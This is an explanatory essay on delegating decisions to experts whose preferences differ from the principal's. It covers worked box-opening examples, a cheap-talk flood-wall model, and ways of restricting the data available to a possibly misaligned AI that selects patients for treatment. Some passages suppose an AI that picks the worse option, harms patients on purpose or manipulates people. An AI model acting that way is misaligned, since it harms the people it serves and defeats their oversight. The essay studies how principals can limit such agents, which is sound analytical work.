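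| Amount he rules out | His expected utility from opening | Does he open it? | Her average payoff before the fee | After the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 10 | Yes | 116.67 | 66.67 |
| 25 | 1.67 | Yes | −25 | −75 |
| 100 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 225 | −1.67 | No | 0 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, so delegating is worth 275/12, or about 22.92 dollars, before the fee. If the fee is due only when he opens the box, delegating is worth −25/12, a loss of about 2.08 dollars. If the fee is due whether or not he opens it, as the phrase "fixed fee" suggests, she loses about 27.08 dollars. She should not hire him in either case, because she could get 0 by leaving the box closed.

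Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the principal should hand the decision over to the expert. They give scores of −700/12 for the expert and −150/12 for the principal, but the expert's score leaves out his fee. In an appendix, they include the fee and give him −400/12, which still looks better than the principal's score.

The remaining problem is that the score counts gains and avoided losses twice, but fees only once. Leaving a box with 100 dollars in it closed counts as a loss of 100, and opening it counts as a gain of 100, so the choice changes the score by 200 but her payoff by only 100. Avoiding a loss has the same double effect, because the calculation counts it as a gain. If the fee counted twice as well, the expert's score would be −100/12, and the score would correctly favour leaving the box closed.

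The formal definition of the score counts gains only from gambles the agent accepts, so an avoided loss is not a gain. That doesn't help here, because a winning box still counts twice. The expert scores 400/12 and the principal 1,050/12, which still favours delegation. It is safest to compare expected payoffs directly. Before introducing the score, Herrmann and colleagues also say that rational delegation requires this comparison. The scores in the main text are unchanged in the version they published in July 2026.

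They are also wrong that the expert's aversion to risk protects the principal from the loss of 400. His utilities expose her to it, because taking square roots shrinks a large loss as much as a large gain. When −400, 100 and 225 are all still possible, he opens the box and she expects to lose 25 before the fee. An expert with her preferences would open it only after ruling out −400. He would be worth 29.17 dollars before any fee, and 16.67 if he charged 50 for each box he opened.

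The general claim still holds after the correction. The misaligned expert is worth hiring if his fixed fee is below $22.92, or if he charges less than $45.83 for each box he opens. But he is worth hiring for what he learns from the other box, and his different attitude to risk makes him less useful.

### Experts who face different decisions

An expert may also have access to decisions that the principal would never get to make. Herrmann and colleagues call this the expert's reach. They illustrate it with five boxes and an expert who has the same beliefs and preferences as the principal. The expert and the principal each get one box, chosen at random from those within their reach, and decide whether to open it.

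| Equally likely contents | Average | Opened? | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Yes | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Yes (no difference) | Both |
| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | No | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Yes | Expert only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Yes | Expert only |

The principal can expect (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, if she acts for herself. If she delegates, she can expect (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9. She gains 1.23 by delegating, although the expert is no better than she is at deciding about any particular box.

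The scores also imply that she should delegate, at −1.57 for the expert and −0.11 for her, but they differ by 1.46. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she would be willing to pay any fee smaller than the margin in the expert's favour. If she took that margin from the scores and paid 1.40, she would be left with 0.5, less than she could have had without him.

An expert's reach can also be a reason not to delegate to him. Suppose the two extra boxes had the same contents as the one that nobody would open. Delegating would then be worth only 2/5 = 0.4, and she should act for herself. She would still value the expert, since he would treat every box as she would. Whether she values him depends on how their choices compare when they have the same options, so it doesn't show whether delegating will bring better or worse options.

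An agent with much better options could be worth using even if it was hostile. If the best contract the principal could get was worth 4 to her, and the agent had to choose between contracts worth 5 and 7, she would gain by delegating even if it always picked the worse one. Herrmann and colleagues recognize that an agent's different options can also count against delegating. An AI system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways of manipulating others, and it may create situations that people would not face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A record of good choices on human problems would give the principal only part of what she needs to know about such a system.

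### Asking a biased expert for advice

When an expert shares the principal's preferences and listening to him takes no time or effort, asking for his advice is never worse than delegating to him, because he has no reason to mislead her, as he might if their preferences differed. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal does better to give control to a better-informed expert than to ask for his advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. Delegation lets the expert use information that he could not credibly pass on, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model it makes him work harder.

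A standard example in economics illustrates this. Suppose the principal has to choose the height of a flood wall. The right height for her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 metre, and her loss is the square of the difference between the height she builds and the right one. The expert knows the right height but always wants the wall b metres higher than that, and they both know this.

If she decides alone, she builds the wall half a metre high, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates, the wall is always b metres too high, so her loss is b².

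If she asks for advice, she can't correct for his bias by subtracting b from his recommendation, because he would expect this and recommend a higher wall. She can believe him only if his advice is vague. When b is 0.1, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the right height is above or below 0.3 metres. She would then build a wall of 0.65 metres if he says above, or 0.15 if he says below. If the right height is exactly 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which she builds. He prefers the higher wall if the right height is above 0.3 and the lower one if it is below, so he tells the truth. Her expected loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.01 if she had let him decide.

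Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, give the general formula. If the expert's advice can divide the possible heights into at most N ranges, her expected loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

When N is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least b², so delegation is better whenever his advice would tell her anything. When b is 0.25 or more, N is 1 and his advice is worthless, so she is choosing between delegating and deciding alone. She should delegate if b² is less than 1/12, which means b is less than about 0.289.

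| Expert's bias (b) | Loss if she delegates | Loss if she asks for advice | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | Delegate |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | Delegate |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | Delegate |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | Delegate |
| 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.083 | Decide alone |

These limits are proportional to her uncertainty. If she already knew that the right height was between 0.4 and 0.6 metres, she should delegate only to an expert with a bias below about 0.058, so the expert with a bias of 0.1 would no longer be worth using.

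The result depends on her being able to adjust the wall by any amount. Ilinov and colleagues say this is why advice could serve her as well as delegation in the pump and valve example, but not here.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. An expert who expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever the principal will accept instead of what his information supports. In some cases, Dessein finds, the principal does best by handing control to an intermediary.

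### When the principal doesn't know the bias

In the flood wall example, the principal knows exactly how the expert's preferences differ from hers. Herrmann and colleagues think this is unrealistic for AI systems, so their principal has credences about the expert's utilities as well as its beliefs. In the example with −5, 3 and 8, she only has to average over the expert's two possible biases.

If she will face the same kind of decision many times, she can also learn from experience. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she delegate in some rounds and decide for herself in others, and gradually favour whichever policy has done better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard algorithm settled on the better policy if payoffs did not vary much. That condition is hard to meet. In the same example, the two policies' average payoffs differ by only 1/12, while the payoff typically varies by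 about 5 from one box to the next. She would have to try each policy about 27,000 times before the difference was twice its standard error. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high.

A decision-maker can instead limit what a misaligned expert could do. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study someone who lets an AI system choose which patients to treat but doesn't know whether it is aligned. She weighs the best possible result against the worst, without assigning a probability to misalignment. She can't check the system's reasoning about each patient, but she can decide how informative its data may be and fix the proportion of patients it treats.

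Suppose a treatment helps 40% of a group of patients and harms the rest, and is worth 1 for each patient it helps and −1 for each patient it harms. Treating no one is worth 0, and treating everyone is worth −0.2 per patient. Now suppose a system must treat 40% of the group and has data that could reveal exactly who would benefit. An aligned system could treat only the patients who would benefit, for a payoff of 0.4 per patient in the group, while a misaligned one could treat only patients who would be harmed, for a payoff of −0.4.

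Now suppose she restricts the data so that they can still show a patient is certain to benefit, but can never put anyone's chance of benefiting below 20%. At most 25% of patients could then be certain to benefit, so she has the system treat that many. In the best case, this is worth 0.25. In the worst case, the system treats patients who each have only a 20% chance of benefiting, which is worth 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.15. Restricting the data reduces the possible loss by more than it reduces the possible gain.

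Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best restrictions are lopsided in this way. If treatment will probably not help a group, the principal can let the data be as conclusive as possible about benefit, but she may want to limit what they show about harm. If treatment will probably help, the reverse is true. A cautious principal lets the system choose only in groups where treatment is about as likely to help as to harm. As she accepts more risk, she also lets it choose in groups where the outcome is easier to predict.
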